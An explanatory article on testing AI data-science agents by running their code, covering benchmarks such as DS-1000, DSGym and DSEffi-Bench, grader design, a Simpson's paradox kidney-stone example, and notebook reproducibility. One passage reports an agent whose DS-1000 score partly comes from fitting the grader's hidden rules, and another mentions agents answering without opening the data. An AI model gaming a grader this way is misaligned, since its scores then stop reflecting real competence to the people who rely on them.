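# Testing AI data-science agents by running their code: benchmarks, notebooks and what they miss

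## What running the code can and cannot show

A data-science agent is a language model that writes analysis code, runs it, reads the output and decides what to do next. A user gives it a question in ordinary language and one or more data files, and it returns a number, a table, a set of predictions or a written finding. Researchers mostly test such agents on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with a common scoring rule. The usual method is execution-based evaluation, which runs the code and checks what it produces instead of comparing its text to a reference solution. This kind of test can show that a program works and that its output matches a stored value, but not that the program carried out the right analysis.

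### How an agent works through a task

Suppose the question is which of two treatments for kidney stones works better, and the file has one row per patient. The agent typically starts by writing two or three lines of code that load the file and print the column names and the first few rows. A program runs those lines and passes the printed text back to the model. The model reads it and writes the next lines, which might count missing values or compute a success rate. If a line fails, the program passes back the error message, and the model can rewrite the line and try again. The loop ends when the model submits an answer.

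Many agents do this in a notebook, a document of code cells and their outputs; Jupyter is the best-known kind. A cell is a block of code that a user or an agent can run on its own. Bai, Huang and Li (2026), in *Demonstration of BobFlow*, sketch the pattern with two cells. One loads a table, filters its rows and prints how many remain; the next aggregates the data, joins two tables and prints the dimensions of the result. The later cell can use the filtered table because a kernel, the running process behind the notebook, keeps variables in memory between cells. (It can also use a variable left over from a cell that someone has since deleted, which causes trouble of its own.)

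The model relies on a harness, the software around it that gives it tools, runs its code and returns the results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes this agent harness from the evaluation harness, which hands out the tasks, records the steps and adds up the grades. It also points out that a test of "an agent" always tests the model and its harness together, so the score reflects both.

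*DSGym* (Nie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a working framework for testing these agents. At each step the model labels what it writes as reasoning, code or a final answer. The harness runs the code in a Jupyter kernel inside a container, a sealed-off computing environment where the agent can read the data files but not alter them. Once the agent submits its answer, a separate clean process scores it, so nothing the agent did in its workspace can interfere with the grading.

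Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists*, write the whole process as a mapping:

$$A(T, D_0, E, M) \rightarrow \big((a_1, o_1, D_1), \dots, (a_n, o_n, D_n), R\big)$$

Here $T$ is the task, $D_0$ the data at the start, $E$ the environment that runs the code, $M$ the language model and $R$ the final result. At step $i$ the agent takes an action $a_i$, usually a piece of code, which leaves the data in state $D_i$ and produces an observation $o_i$. The full record of steps, code and outputs is called the trajectory. Each observation shows only part of the data. For example, an agent that prints five rows of a 700-row table has read only those five rows. A check on the final answer uses only $R$, not the steps that led to it.

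### Why graders run the code

To score a run, a benchmark needs a reference answer (the stored result it treats as correct) and a grader (the program or model that decides whether an output counts as correct). For its analysis questions, DSGym uses one of the simplest kinds of grader, which requires the answer to match the reference exactly, apart from a small tolerance for numerical error.

A grader that runs the code can accept any program that gives the right result. An older method, which measures how closely a program's text resembles a reference program, can give a correct program a low score. For example, a success rate can be computed with a grouping function, a loop or a database query, and the three programs share almost no text. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper on OpenAI's Codex model, made this objection to text matching and counted a program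 as correct if it passed a set of tests. Anthropic lists speed, low cost, objectivity and reproducibility as the strengths of graders written in code, and says their main weakness is that they can reject a valid answer in a form nobody anticipated.

Graders for data analysis especially need to allow for different methods because, as Zhou and colleagues note, an analytical task rarely has a single canonical solution. Two competent analysts may clean the same table in a different order and fit different models. A grader that checks only the result can pass either approach, but it also passes a bad method that produces the stored number.

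### Four questions behind one score

A single pass or fail can blur the answers to four questions:

1. Did the code run? That is, did it finish without an error and leave an output in the required form?
2. Did it return the expected output, meaning one that matches the reference answer within the allowed tolerance?
3. Was the analysis plan sensible? The plan is the set of choices an analyst makes before and during the work: data, variables, exclusions, method and checks.
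4. Is the conclusion valid? Do the data and the method support the claim that a reader will take away?

A computer can easily check whether code ran and whether its output matches the expected answer. Judging a plan or a conclusion takes knowledge of the subject and of where the data came from. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in their survey of benchmarks, *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?*, which treats successful execution, correct outputs and defensible analysis decisions as separate targets.

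The gap between code that runs and code that gives the right answer is the easiest to measure, and it can be wide. In *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?*, Necula (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 5 thirty requests for figures from Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, and repeated each request three times under each set of conditions. Given only the task and the required output format, the model wrote programs that ran in 71 of 90 cases and were exactly correct in 25. When Necula added a card listing the codes and units in the relevant dataset, the number of correct programs rose to 46, but the number that ran changed only slightly, to 69, so the improvement would not have been visible from the execution rate alone.

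When the model also had up to three attempts and received error messages, all 90 programs ran and 69 were correct. The other 21 ran but failed, though some of them may not be bad analyses. Necula's standard of correctness covers the dataset, the filters, the shape of the result, the values and the unit, and in 15 of the 21 the earliest failed check concerned shape or unit. Some of those faults are closer to formatting errors than to misreadings of the data. Others would matter a good deal to a reader, since a change of two percent is not the same as a change of two percentage points.

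Other benchmarks show the same gap. On ScienceAgentBench, an earlier set of 102 scientific data tasks, Zhang and colleagues report that programs written by a version of Claude ran 92.2% of the time but succeeded 32.4% of the time, even counting the best of three attempts. Predictive modelling has no single right answer, so DSGym compares the agent's predictions with those of human entrants in past Kaggle data-science competitions. On its harder competitions, Nie and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 at high reasoning effort produced a valid submission 85.7% of the time but beat the median human entry 14.3% of the time. These models date from 2025 or before, and stronger ones have since appeared, so the percentages are probably more out of date than the distinction between producing output that runs or is valid and doing the task well.

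None of these figures measures the quality of an agent's plan or conclusion, which requires a different kind of benchmark. BLADE, for instance, compares an agent's choice of variables, data transformations and statistical models with choices that experts consider defensible. Zhang and colleagues cite its finding that analyses can run and still cover few of the experts' combinations of these choices.

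### The kidney-stone example

A well-known medical dataset separates all four questions. Charig, Webb and colleagues (1986), in *Comparison of Treatment of Renal Calculi*, compared ways of removing kidney stones. Two of their groups had 350 patients each. One group had open surgery, here treatment A. The other had percutaneous nephrolithotomy, a keyhole operation through a small cut in the skin, here treatment B. The study counted a treatment as successful if after three months the stones were gone or smaller than 2 mm. Bonovas and Piovani (2023), in *Simpson's Paradox in Clinical Research*, give the results by stone size:

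| Stones | A: open surgery | B: keyhole operation |
|---|---|---|
| Small (under 2 cm) | 81 of 87 (93.1%) | 234 of 270 (86.7%) |
| Large (2 cm or more) | 192 of 263 (73.0%) | 55 of 80 (68.8%) |
| All | 273 of 350 (78.0%) | 289 of 350 (82.6%) |

Treatment B has the higher success rate overall, but treatment A has the higher rate among both small and large stones. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined.

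Suppose an agent receives these records as a file, `stones.csv`, with columns for treatment, stone size and success (1 or 0), and the question "Which treatment works better?" It might write this cell:

```python
import pandas as pd

df = pd.read_csv("stones.csv")
rates = df.groupby("treatment")["success"].mean()
print(rates.round(2))
print(rates.idxmax(), "is better")
```

The cell prints 0.78 for A, 0.83 for B, and then "B is better". There is no error and no warning. The code ran.

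Whether the program returned the expected output depends on the reference answer the task's author stored. If the author also pooled all the patients, that answer is the rates 0.780 and 0.826 and the winner B. With a tolerance of half a percentage point, the agent's rates and letter both match, and the grader passes the run. It would also pass any other program that pooled the patients, however it was written. An agent that split the patients by stone size and answered "A" would fail.

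The grader functioned correctly here, and B would be the right answer if the question had been "Which treatment had the higher overall success rate?" But the question used the word "works", so it was about what a treatment does to a patient, while the code computes what happened to two groups of patients who were not alike. Bonovas and Piovani report that 270 of the 357 patients with small stones had the keyhole operation (B) and 263 of the 343 with large stones had open surgery (A), so A was used for most of the harder cases. According to Bottou (2018), in *Confounding*, doctors tried to avoid open surgery and its complications except for patients with very large stones.

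The arithmetic shows how much that matters. Each overall rate is an average of the rates for small and large stones, weighted by how many patients of each kind had that treatment:

- A: 0.249 × 93.1% + 0.751 × 73.0% = 78.0%
- B: 0.771 × 86.7% + 0.229 × 68.8% = 82.6%

About three quarters of the cases in B's average are easier ones, while about three quarters of those in A's are harder. Recalculating both averages with the same mix of patients, 357 with small stones and 343 with large ones from the two groups combined, gives 83.3% for A and 77.9% for B.

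A sensible plan would therefore have included a check on whether the two groups were comparable before comparing them. In code the difference is tiny: the agent groups by `["size", "treatment"]` where it had grouped by `"treatment"`. Nothing in the output of the original cell would prompt the change, because two plausible percentages look the same whether or not the groups are alike. (CausalPitfalls, a benchmark that Du, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning*, built around errors of this sort, varies exactly this: the easiest version of its Simpson's paradox question names the variable to adjust for, and the hardest gives no hint.)

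Storing the size-adjusted comparison as the reference answer would make the task a better test, because running the code would then catch this particular mistake. But someone has to work out the right analysis first, and an execution check is only as good as the judgement behind its reference answer. Even then, if the grader looks only at the letter, an agent that guessed would pass half the time.

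The data support a weaker conclusion than "A is better", partly because the difference could be due to chance. A conventional 95% interval for the pooled difference runs from about 1 percentage point in A's favour to 10 in B's. For the size-adjusted difference, it runs from about 1 point in B's favour to 12 in A's. Both intervals include zero, so neither result establishes which is better, even before considering causes.

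The groups may also differ in other ways. Bottou gives the example of an experienced surgeon, whose availability could affect both the choice of operation and its result. Including this in the records could reverse the conclusion again. *Simpson's Paradox with Any Given Number of Factors* (2025) uses the same kidney-stone figures to introduce a general construction in which the conclusion reverses repeatedly as the analyst adds factors.

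Splitting the data isn't always right, either. Comparing patients with similar stones makes sense because stone size was set before treatment and influenced which treatment the doctor chose. Suppose the extra column instead recorded something the treatment caused, such as a complication after the operation. Splitting by that column could hide part of the treatment's real effect, and the pooled comparison might be the better guide. The right analysis would differ even if every count in the table stayed the same, because it depends on how the data arose. Comparing the agent's numbers with stored numbers therefore can't check whether the agent took this into account.

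Which treatment is better also depends on which outcomes count. The success rates in the table describe stones after three months and leave out complications and cost. Charig and colleagues estimated the total cost to the British health service at £3,500 for open surgery and £1,861 for the keyhole operation. They also reported that shockwave lithotripsy, which breaks up stones without an incision, had a 92% success rate and was cheaper than either. A doctor in 1986 could have accepted the size-adjusted figures and still sent most patients for something other than open surgery.

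## Short code problems graded by tests

The kidney-stone comparison is a small but complete analysis. Most early benchmarks for data-science code set much smaller tasks, such as writing one notebook cell or answering a programming question. The answer is usually a few lines of code with a definite right result. Such tasks leave little room for choosing a plan, but researchers used them to work out how to grade code by running it, and newer benchmarks still rely on the same methods.

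### Scoring code by its text

Of the older scores that compare a program's text with a reference solution, the strictest is exact match, which gives credit only if the two are identical. BLEU, a measure from machine translation, gives partial credit for shared runs of words:

$$\text{BLEU} = \min\left(1,\; e^{1 - r/c}\right)\,(p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}$$

Here $p_n$ is the share of $n$-word runs in the generated text that also occur in the reference, $c$ is the length of the generated text and $r$ the length of the reference. The first factor lowers the score of a text shorter than the reference. Papers usually multiply the result by 100.

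Suppose the reference solution for the pooled kidney-stone rates is `df.groupby("treatment")["success"].mean()`. A model that writes `.sum()` instead of `.mean()` gets the number of successes, 273 and 289, instead of the rates. Its code still gets a BLEU score of 79 if each name, quoted string and punctuation mark counts as a word. The line `df.pivot_table(index="treatment", values="success")` gives the correct rates but scores 0 because it shares no run of three words with the reference.

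Huang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Execution-based Evaluation for Data Science Code Generation Models*, measured how far the two kinds of score diverge in practice. Their dataset, ExeDS, has 534 problems from 278 public notebooks. For each one the model receives the preceding cells, the column names and a written description, and must produce the next cell. The grader runs that cell and compares its printed output with the original's, after rounding numbers to two decimal places and stripping out explanatory text. Four of the eight models they tested show the pattern:

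| Model | BLEU | Exact text match | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGPT | 26.4 | 1.5% | 12.7% |
| PyMT5 | 25.7 | 2.8% | 19.7% |
| Codex | 3.9 | 0.0% | 27.7% |
| JuPyT5 | 35.3 | 6.2% | 31.6% |

Codex produced more than twice as many correct outputs as CodeGPT but scored only about a seventh as high on BLEU. Part of the reason is probably that Huang and colleagues had trained the other models, but not Codex, further on notebooks from the same collection, which gave them practice in writing in the style of the reference code. Text scores aren't useless here, since JuPyT5 leads on every measure, but ranking the models by BLEU would have put Codex near the bottom.

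Comparing printed output also has faults. Huang and colleagues looked at 50 of JuPyT5's wrong outputs and found that in 4 the code did the right thing but never printed the result, and in 12 it printed too much. Their example of a misleadingly high BLEU score is one of these. The task was to show a table's dimensions, and the model printed a full summary of the table that included the correct numbers of rows and columns. The grader marked this wrong, although a person would have found the answer there.

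### Tests from teaching notebooks

A test can avoid the printing problem by inspecting the program's variables directly. Python tests usually do this with an assert statement, which stops the program with an error if a condition is false. Most notebooks have no asserts, but programming teachers write them to mark homework. In *Training and Evaluating a Jupyter Notebook Data Science Assistant*, Chandel, Clement and colleagues (2022) collected about 33,000 notebooks that students had uploaded from courses using nbgrader, a marking tool. Of these, 2,134 ran from start to finish with their data and standard libraries, and only 306 of those also had asserts that referred to something the student's cell was supposed to define. Those 306 notebooks became DSP (Data Science Problems), which has 1,119 problems with about two asserts each.

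The authors' JuPyT5 model solved 77.5% of the problems, though this counts a problem as solved if any of 100 attempts passed. The model could also read the cell containing the tests. With one following cell in view, its performance doubled compared with a version that read only the three cells before the gap. And whenever it worked on a problem, the earlier cells held correct solutions, so a mistake never carried over to the next problem. (ARCADE, a benchmark from later in 2022, made more of the dependence between cells.)

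Fewer of the problems involve data science than the name suggests. Chandel and colleagues sorted a random sample of 50 by hand and found that about a third were data analysis or machine learning. The rest were mostly mathematics exercises and general programming, such as writing a merge sort.

### How DS-1000 grades a program

To collect problems that working programmers really had, Lai, Li and colleagues (2022) built *DS-1000* from questions on Stack Overflow, a programming question-and-answer site. They kept questions with an accepted answer, at least one vote and at least 1,000 views, then chose 451 from a sample of these that were useful, clear and possible to test. They wrote variants to reach 1,000 problems: 152 reword the question, 235 change the required result without making the problem harder, and 162 are deliberately harder. The variants were partly meant to guard against memorisation,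 since Codex had recited stored solutions in a pilot test on a popular set of NumPy exercises.

The problems cover seven Python libraries. Pandas (tables) and NumPy (arrays of numbers) account for 511 of the problems. The rest use Matplotlib (plots), Scikit-learn (machine learning), SciPy (scientific computing), or PyTorch and TensorFlow (neural networks).

A question on a web forum usually can't be run as it stands, so five people spent about 1,200 hours preparing the problems. For each one, they wrote an executable context, about nine lines of code that import the library, create the example data and fix the name of the variable that must hold the result. The model fills a gap in this code. The reference solutions average 3.6 lines. The team also froze the library versions, because a line that works in one version can fail in another, and corrected the forum's answers where necessary. One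 question was how to find column names that contain "spike" but don't exactly match it, and the top-voted answer ignored the second condition.

The harness grades a program by running it on test inputs and comparing its results with the reference results. Each problem has 1.6 test cases on average, some taken from the example in the original question and some added for the benchmark. The comparison varies with the problem because a plain equality test would reject many correct programs. For decimal answers, the grader allows for rounding error, since two correct programs can differ in the last digits.

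Random output needs a different comparison. One problem calls for random samples from a log-uniform distribution, in which the logarithm of the value is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range. Even the reference solution gives different numbers each time it runs. The grader therefore draws 10,000 values from the reference and compares them with the model's 10,000 using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic,

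$$D = \max_x \left| F_{\text{model}}(x) - F_{\text{ref}}(x) \right|$$

where $F(x)$ is the share of samples at or below $x$. The program passes if $D$ is at most 0.1. Two correct samples of this size will typically differ by about 0.01. The obvious mistake is to draw from an ordinary uniform distribution, and over the range in this test, from 1 to $e$, that gives a $D$ of about 0.12. So the threshold catches it, though without much to spare, and a distribution that was only slightly wrong would pass.

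Many questions also leave choices open, such as the colours of a plot. For Matplotlib problems, the grader accepts the model's image if it exactly matches the reference image. Otherwise, it checks the plot object for the requested properties. For "Plot y over x and show blue dashed grid lines", for example, it checks that grid lines exist and what colour they are. The allowed differences were chosen case by case, so each test includes a small judgement about what the question meant.

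For 19.4% of the problems (36.4% of the NumPy ones), the grader checks the output and also requires or bans particular keywords or functions, usually to rule out slow code. Libraries such as NumPy and pandas have vectorised operations, which process a whole array or column at once. Looping over the values in Python can give the same result, but much more slowly. Where the person asking wanted to avoid loops, the grader parses the submitted code and rejects it if `for` or `while` appears.

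Lai and colleagues also audited the grader. They took 10 problems from each library, had Codex write 40 programs for each problem, and reviewed all 2,800 by hand. They found that 1.8% of the programs the grader accepted were wrong and 0.5% of those it rejected were right. Errors were more common when counted by problem, since four of the 70 problems (5.7%) had at least one wrong program that passed, and four had at least one right program that failed.

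Those rates depend on Codex as well as the grader. A stronger model makes fewer gross mistakes, and its remaining errors may be the kind that one or two tests miss. False rejections also matter more as scores rise. A few wrongly rejected solutions hardly affect a score of 43.3%, the best result in 2022, but they would be a large share of the failures of a model that solved nearly every problem.

### A worked problem

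Here is an invented problem in the style of DS-1000. A table holds temperature readings from several weather stations, in order of time. The task is to add a column, `record`, with the highest reading so far at each station, without using a Python loop. The model receives this context:

```python
import pandas as pd

df = pd.DataFrame({"station": ["A", "A", "B", "B"],
                   "temp":    [3, 5, 6, 4]})
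# the solution goes here
print(df)
```

The visible example gives the expected column as 3, 5, 6, 6. A hidden test uses the same stations with temperatures 7, 5, 2, 4, for which the right answer is 7, 7, 2, 4. Three possible solutions are:

```python
# grouped
df["record"] = df.groupby("station")["temp"].cummax()

# ungrouped
df["record"] = df["temp"].cummax()

# loop
best, out = {}, []
for s, t in zip(df["station"], df["temp"]):
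    best[s] = max(t, best.get(s, t))
    out.append(best[s])
df["record"] = out
```

| Solution | Visible example | Hidden test | Ban on loops | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grouped | 3, 5, 6, 6 | 7, 7, 2, 4 | obeys | pass |
| Ungrouped | 3, 5, 6, 6 | 7, 7, 7, 7 | obeys | fail |
| Loop | 3, 5, 6, 6 | 7, 7, 2, 4 | breaks | fail |

The ungrouped version carries station A's record over to station B. The visible example doesn't reveal this error because B's first reading is higher than every reading at A. If the same had been true in the hidden test, the wrong program would have passed.

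The loop's output is right on both tests, so it fails only because of the keyword rule. But it also has a bug that neither test would catch. Suppose station A records 7, then a missing value, then 5. The pandas method leaves the gap blank and gives 7 for the last reading. The loop gives 5 because any comparison with a missing value is false in Python. The missing value therefore replaces 7 as the record, and 5 then replaces the missing value. Real sensor data often has gaps. With one or two tests per problem, the grader catches such a bug only if the author thought of that kind of input.

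### Longer programs and more tests

Later benchmarks address DS-1000's short solutions and small number of tests. *DSCodeBench* (Ouyang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses longer pieces of code from GitHub, a site where programmers share their projects, with hundreds of generated tests for each. *DSEffi-Bench* (Gong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) again draws on Stack Overflow, this time for questions about slow code, and scores running time as well as correctness. Each has 1,000 problems.

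| | DS-1000 | DSCodeBench | DSEffi-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average words in the description | 140 | 474 | 358 |
| Average lines in the reference solution | 3.6 | 22.5 | 27.5 |
| Average tests per problem | 1.6 | 200 | 39 |
| Best score in the original evaluation | 43.3% (Codex) | 39.2% (GPT-4o) | 66.9% (GPT-5.4) |

DSCodeBench has 200,000 tests, too many to write by hand, so a language model wrote a script for each problem that generates random valid inputs. The grader compares the candidate program's output with the reference program's on each input. On average, 105 of GPT-4o's 1,000 programs passed some tests and failed others. A grader with a single test per problem would have accepted some of those programs, raising GPT-4o's score by up to ten points.

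Ouyang and colleagues assume that the reference program is right, and a pass means that the candidate program agrees with it. Adding more tests doesn't make the reference right. Their example is a function that computes the contrastive loss, which is used to train neural networks to match related items. Its last line multiplies the result by twice a setting called the temperature. A competent programmer told only to compute a contrastive loss would have little reason to add that factor, and without it would fail nearly every test.

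Scores depend a great deal on how much the problem description reveals. In the 2025 version of the benchmark, the descriptions averaged 276 words, and GPT-4o solved 20.2% of the problems. The version that Ouyang and colleagues published in March 2026 added a step-by-step outline of the program's logic, and the same model solved 39.2%. The number of problems for each library and the average length of the solutions had not changed, so the fuller descriptions probably account for most of the rise. The earlier score partly measured how well a model could guess what somebody else's code did, while the later one is closer to measuring how well it turns a specification into code. The model doesn't decide how to analyse the data in either version, because the reference program already contains that decision.

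In the published version, GPT-4o was well ahead of the older GPT-3.5-turbo overall, but it solved 21.0% of the Matplotlib problems and GPT-3.5-turbo solved 31.1%. Matplotlib had been Codex's best library on DS-1000. Ouyang and colleagues conclude that visualisation is hard for models. They may be right, but the two benchmarks also grade plots differently. Theirs requires the model's image to be more than 50% similar to the reference image, whereas DS-1000 checks for the properties in the request. A good plot with a different layout could therefore fail on their benchmark and pass on DS-1000.

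### Timing the code

A ban on loops is a rough way to keep out slow code. It would still allow a solution to the weather-station problem that splits the table by station and calls a small Python function on each piece. Gong and colleagues give a nearly identical example, in which calling a function on each piece returns the same output as the built-in running maximum but takes about ten times as long.

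DSEffi-Bench measures the time directly. For each problem, two experienced programmers wrote fast reference solutions and agreed on one. The harness runs each candidate on an average of 27 inputs that test correctness and 12 larger ones that test it under load, and fails any program that takes more than five seconds on a test. A correct program that takes time $t$ then gets an efficiency score:

$$\text{Beyond} = \frac{\log t_{\max} - \log t}{\log t_{\max} - \log t_{\min}}$$

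where $t_{\min}$ and $t_{\max}$ are the times of the fastest and slowest correct solutions in a pool from 16 models and the human reference. If the fastest takes 0.01 seconds and the slowest takes 1 second, a program that takes 0.1 seconds scores 0.5. Without the logarithms it would score 0.91, and nearly half of all correct programs would have scored above 0.95. The spread really is that wide: on the median problem, the slowest correct solution took 14.5 times as long as the fastest. One drawback is that the scale depends on the pool, so adding a new model can change everyone else's score.

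GPT-5.4 solved the most problems, 66.9%, and averaged 71.7 out of 100 for efficiency on those it solved. Kimi-K2.5, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, solved only 40.2% but had the highest efficiency, 73.6. That might have been because it solved only the easier problems, but it still came first when Gong and colleagues compared six models on the 131 problems that all six had solved. The human reference solutions averaged 86.6.

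The causes of slow code have also changed since DS-1000 set its keyword rules. Gong and colleagues paired the slowest and fastest correct solutions to 868 problems and classified the reason for each gap. Explicit loops were the reason in 29.6% of cases when an open model specialised for code wrote the slow program, and in 7.3% when one of the leading closed models did. The closed models' most common fault was using heavier tools than the task needed, which a list of banned keywords would not catch.

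### Whether the scores still separate models

DS-1000's results page, *DS1000*, lists no model released after 2024. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o is in first place with 59.9%. That score is hard to interpret, because Ouyang and colleagues tested GPT-4o on the same benchmark and got 45.1%. They partly blame the format, because models often returned nothing or code that didn't fit the gap. The results page shows signs of the same problem. The basic version of CodeLlama-70B scores 39.8%, while the version trained to follow instructions scores 8.7%. Instruction training probably made the model worse at filling a gap in the required form, rather than destroying most of its knowledge of pandas.

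Researchers still use DS-1000, now to test agents as well as single answers. It is part of AstaBench, a suite of tests for AI systems that assist with research. *Competing at Every Price Point with Agentic Evolution* (2026) describes an agent for DS-1000 in which three models from different companies each write a program. The agent runs all three and accepts a result that most of them agree on. It also rewrites loops as vectorised code because the hidden rules sometimes require it, so part of the gain in score comes from fitting the grader. DSCodeBench is in a similar position to DS-1000, since its published results cover only models from 2024 or earlier.

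DSEffi-Bench has the most recent results, from August 2026, and its correctness scores are still well spread out, from 17.1% to 66.9%. The gaps between its closely ranked models can be checked with a simple test that DS-1000's results page applies to pairs of models. The test ignores the problems on which both models did equally well, treats each remaining one as a coin toss, and calculates how likely such an uneven split would be by chance. On DSEffi-Bench, GPT-5.4 solved 47 more problems than GPT-5.4-mini, a significant gap unless the two models disagreed on more than about 550 of the 1,000 problems, which seems unlikely. GPT-5.4-mini solved 9 more than Claude Opus 4.6, which would be significant only if they had disagreed on fewer than about 20, so the benchmark can't reliably rank those two.

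## The notebook as the place where code runs

DS-1000 and its successors run each program from a fixed starting point, so nothing run earlier can affect the result. Analysts and agents mostly build on code they have already run. The cells of a notebook share one kernel, so a cell's output depends on its own code and on everything that ran before it, including code that is no longer in the notebook.

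### One cell run twice

Suppose a file lists household incomes in euros, with a mean of 40,000, and a notebook has three cells:

```python
# cell 1
df = pd.read_csv("households.csv")

# cell 2
df["income"] = df["income"] / 1000

# cell 3
print(df["income"].mean())
```

When run in order, the cells print 40.0, the mean income in thousands of euros. If someone runs cell 2 twice before running cell 3, the result is 0.04. The second run uses the `income` column in the kernel's memory instead of reloading the file. Those values are already in thousands, and the cell divides them by 1,000 again. Python raises no error because the division is valid.

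An agent can do this by accident. If cell 2 had a second line with a misspelt column name, Python would do the division and then stop at the misspelling. The agent would read the error message, correct the name and submit the whole cell again, which would divide the incomes a second time.

The saved notebook has the same three cells in either case, and the code looks right. Only the numbers that Jupyter puts beside the cells show the difference. The kernel numbers each run in order, so the cells are numbered 1, 2, 3 in the first case and 1, 3, 4 in the second. In *A Large-scale Study about Quality and Reproducibility of Jupyter Notebooks*, Pimentel, Murta and colleagues describe two other ways a notebook can stop matching the kernel's memory. A user can run a cell and then delete it, which also leaves a gap in the numbers, or run a cell and then edit it, which leaves no gap.

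Most notebooks have gaps in their execution numbers, so a gap is only a weak warning. Pimentel and colleagues collected 1.4 million notebooks from GitHub. Among those with an unambiguous running order, 76.9% had at least one gap, and in 36.4% the user had run cells in a different order from the one on the page. Many gaps are harmless, because rerunning a cell that only prints a table changes nothing.

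Someone would probably notice a mean income of 0.04. A cell that drops the highest 1% of incomes as outliers is more dangerous, because running it twice drops about 2% and gives a different but still believable mean. The usual protection is to write cells that give the same result however often they run. The line `df["income_k"] = df["income"] / 1000` does this by leaving the original column unchanged.

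### Whether published notebooks run again

Pimentel and colleagues also tried to rerun 863,878 Python notebooks, following the numbers beside the cells, and compared the new outputs with the saved ones. Their counts give this breakdown:

| Outcome | Notebooks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Required libraries would not install | 75,059 | 8.7% |
| Stopped at a missing library | 252,517 | 29.2% |
| Stopped at an undefined name | 125,548 | 14.5% |
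| Stopped at a missing or unreadable file | 108,767 | 12.6% |
| Stopped at another error | 83,644 | 9.7% |
| Took more than five minutes | 9,982 | 1.2% |
| Ran, with different results | 173,487 | 20.1% |
| Ran, with the same results | 34,836 | 4.0% |

Missing libraries were the largest cause of failure. A notebook file doesn't record which versions of which libraries it needs, so the author has to list them separately, and only 13.7% of these notebooks came with such a list. Notebooks with a list failed on a missing library more often (45.2%) than notebooks without one (31.2%). Many of the lists must have been incomplete, and the team gave the notebooks without one a large standard bundle of scientific packages, which probably explains the difference.

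Undefined names are the error most closely tied to kernel state. They occur when a cell uses a variable that no earlier cell has defined, for instance because the author deleted the cell that defined it. The study's method may have caused some of these errors, since a few notebooks that failed in the recorded order might have run from top to bottom.

The 4.0% figure is harsh because results were compared character by character, so a printed date or memory address was enough to make them count as different. A later rerun ignored such details and changes in images, but results still matched for only about 15% of notebooks at best. Also, many notebooks on GitHub are homework or experiments that nobody meant to run again.

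Notebooks that accompany scientific papers ought to do better. Samuel and Mietchen (2022), in *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications*, searched a large archive of biomedical articles for links to notebooks on GitHub and reran what they could. Samuel and Mietchen (2023) repeated the search two years after the first, under the same title, when the archive had almost three times as many:

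| Notebooks | First run (2021) | Second run (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Found | 9,625 | 27,271 |
| In Python | 8,160 | 22,578 |
| With a standard list of required libraries | 4,169 | 15,817 |
| With all listed libraries installed | 2,684 | 10,388 |
| Ran without errors | 396 | 1,203 |
| Gave identical results | 245 | 879 |

Of the notebooks that started running, 14.8% finished in the first round and 11.6% in the second. Most failures again came from badly documented libraries. In 2023, 73% of the notebooks that finished gave the published result, compared with 17% in the GitHub study. Part of that difference may be due to how strictly each team compared outputs.

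Anyone who builds a benchmark from public notebooks runs into the same problem, as Chandel and colleagues did with their teaching notebooks, so the benchmark represents an unusually tidy minority of notebooks.

### Restarting the kernel, and what that misses

The standard remedy is to restart the kernel, which empties its memory, and run every cell once from top to bottom. Pimentel and colleagues recommend doing this before sharing a notebook. In the income example, rerunning the notebook this way gives 40.0 again. Any code that relied on a deleted cell now fails, which exposes the deletion, and the outputs of edited cells are replaced with what the current code produces.

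But a restart clears the kernel's memory, not the disk. Suppose the notebook ends by saving the table back to `households.csv`. The first full run prints 40.0 and saves the incomes in thousands. The next run starts with an empty kernel and executes every cell in order, but it prints 0.04 because it divides the incomes by 1,000 again.

A restart doesn't change the computer's libraries or folders, so a notebook can pass this check on its author's machine and fail everywhere else. For this reason, Pimentel and colleagues also advise authors to specify the exact version of every library, use file paths relative to the project, and test in a clean environment. Cells that draw random numbers or download live data may give different answers after every restart without raising an error.

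A restart also doesn't correct a mistake in the analysis itself. The kidney-stone cell that pooled all the patients will show B as better every time it runs. Samuel and Mietchen distinguish computational reproducibility (running the same code on the same data) from inferential reproducibility (reaching the same scientific conclusion). The first can still help with the second. They mention an epidemiology paper whose authors published a working notebook. Other researchers used it to reproduce the calculations, which eventually led to the paper's retraction.

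### Keeping one run apart from the next

A benchmark may run an agent on hundreds of tasks, many of them at once, and leftovers from one run could change the score of another. Nie and colleagues designed DSGym to prevent this. A manager program starts every run in a new container with its own Jupyter kernel, so the agent can't pick up variables, files or half-trained models from an earlier attempt, and two agents working at the same time can't overwrite each other's work. The container also includes the libraries needed for its type of task, such as bioinformatics packages, which addresses the most common reason that published notebooks fail.

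Because the data files are read-only, no agent can overwrite the original incomes with divided ones, and every run starts from the same data. The agent saves its intermediate files in a separate workspace. Limits on processor use, memory and time keep an endless loop or an enormous table from delaying everything else. These limits are also part of the test, because an agent that chooses a sound but slow method may run out of time.

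DSGym grades in a separate process because the agent's code could otherwise change how the grader works, even by accident. For example, a cell containing `round = 2` replaces Python's rounding function with the number 2, and any grading code that later called `round` in that kernel would fail.

All this separates one run from another. Within a run, the kernel keeps its memory on purpose, so that the agent doesn't have to reload a large dataset or retrain a model at every step. An agent in DSGym can therefore still divide the incomes twice. The grader scores the answer that the agent submitted, which may not be the answer its cells would give from a fresh kernel. (Isolation also doesn't stop an agent from answering without opening the data at all, which Nie and colleagues tested for separately.)

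### Requests that depend on earlier cells

Part of working in a shared kernel is knowing what earlier code has created. *Natural Language to Code Generation in Interactive Data Science Notebooks* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2022) introduced ARCADE, a benchmark that tests this with series of linked requests. It has 1,082 problems in 136 notebooks (133 according to the paper's own table), all using pandas. In one notebook about video games, the first request is to split a text column of playing times into a minimum and a maximum. A later one asks for the average maximum completion time of the Fallout games added in 2021, which is easy if the model uses the column created for the first request. Another request refers to "that year", meaning the answer to the previous question.

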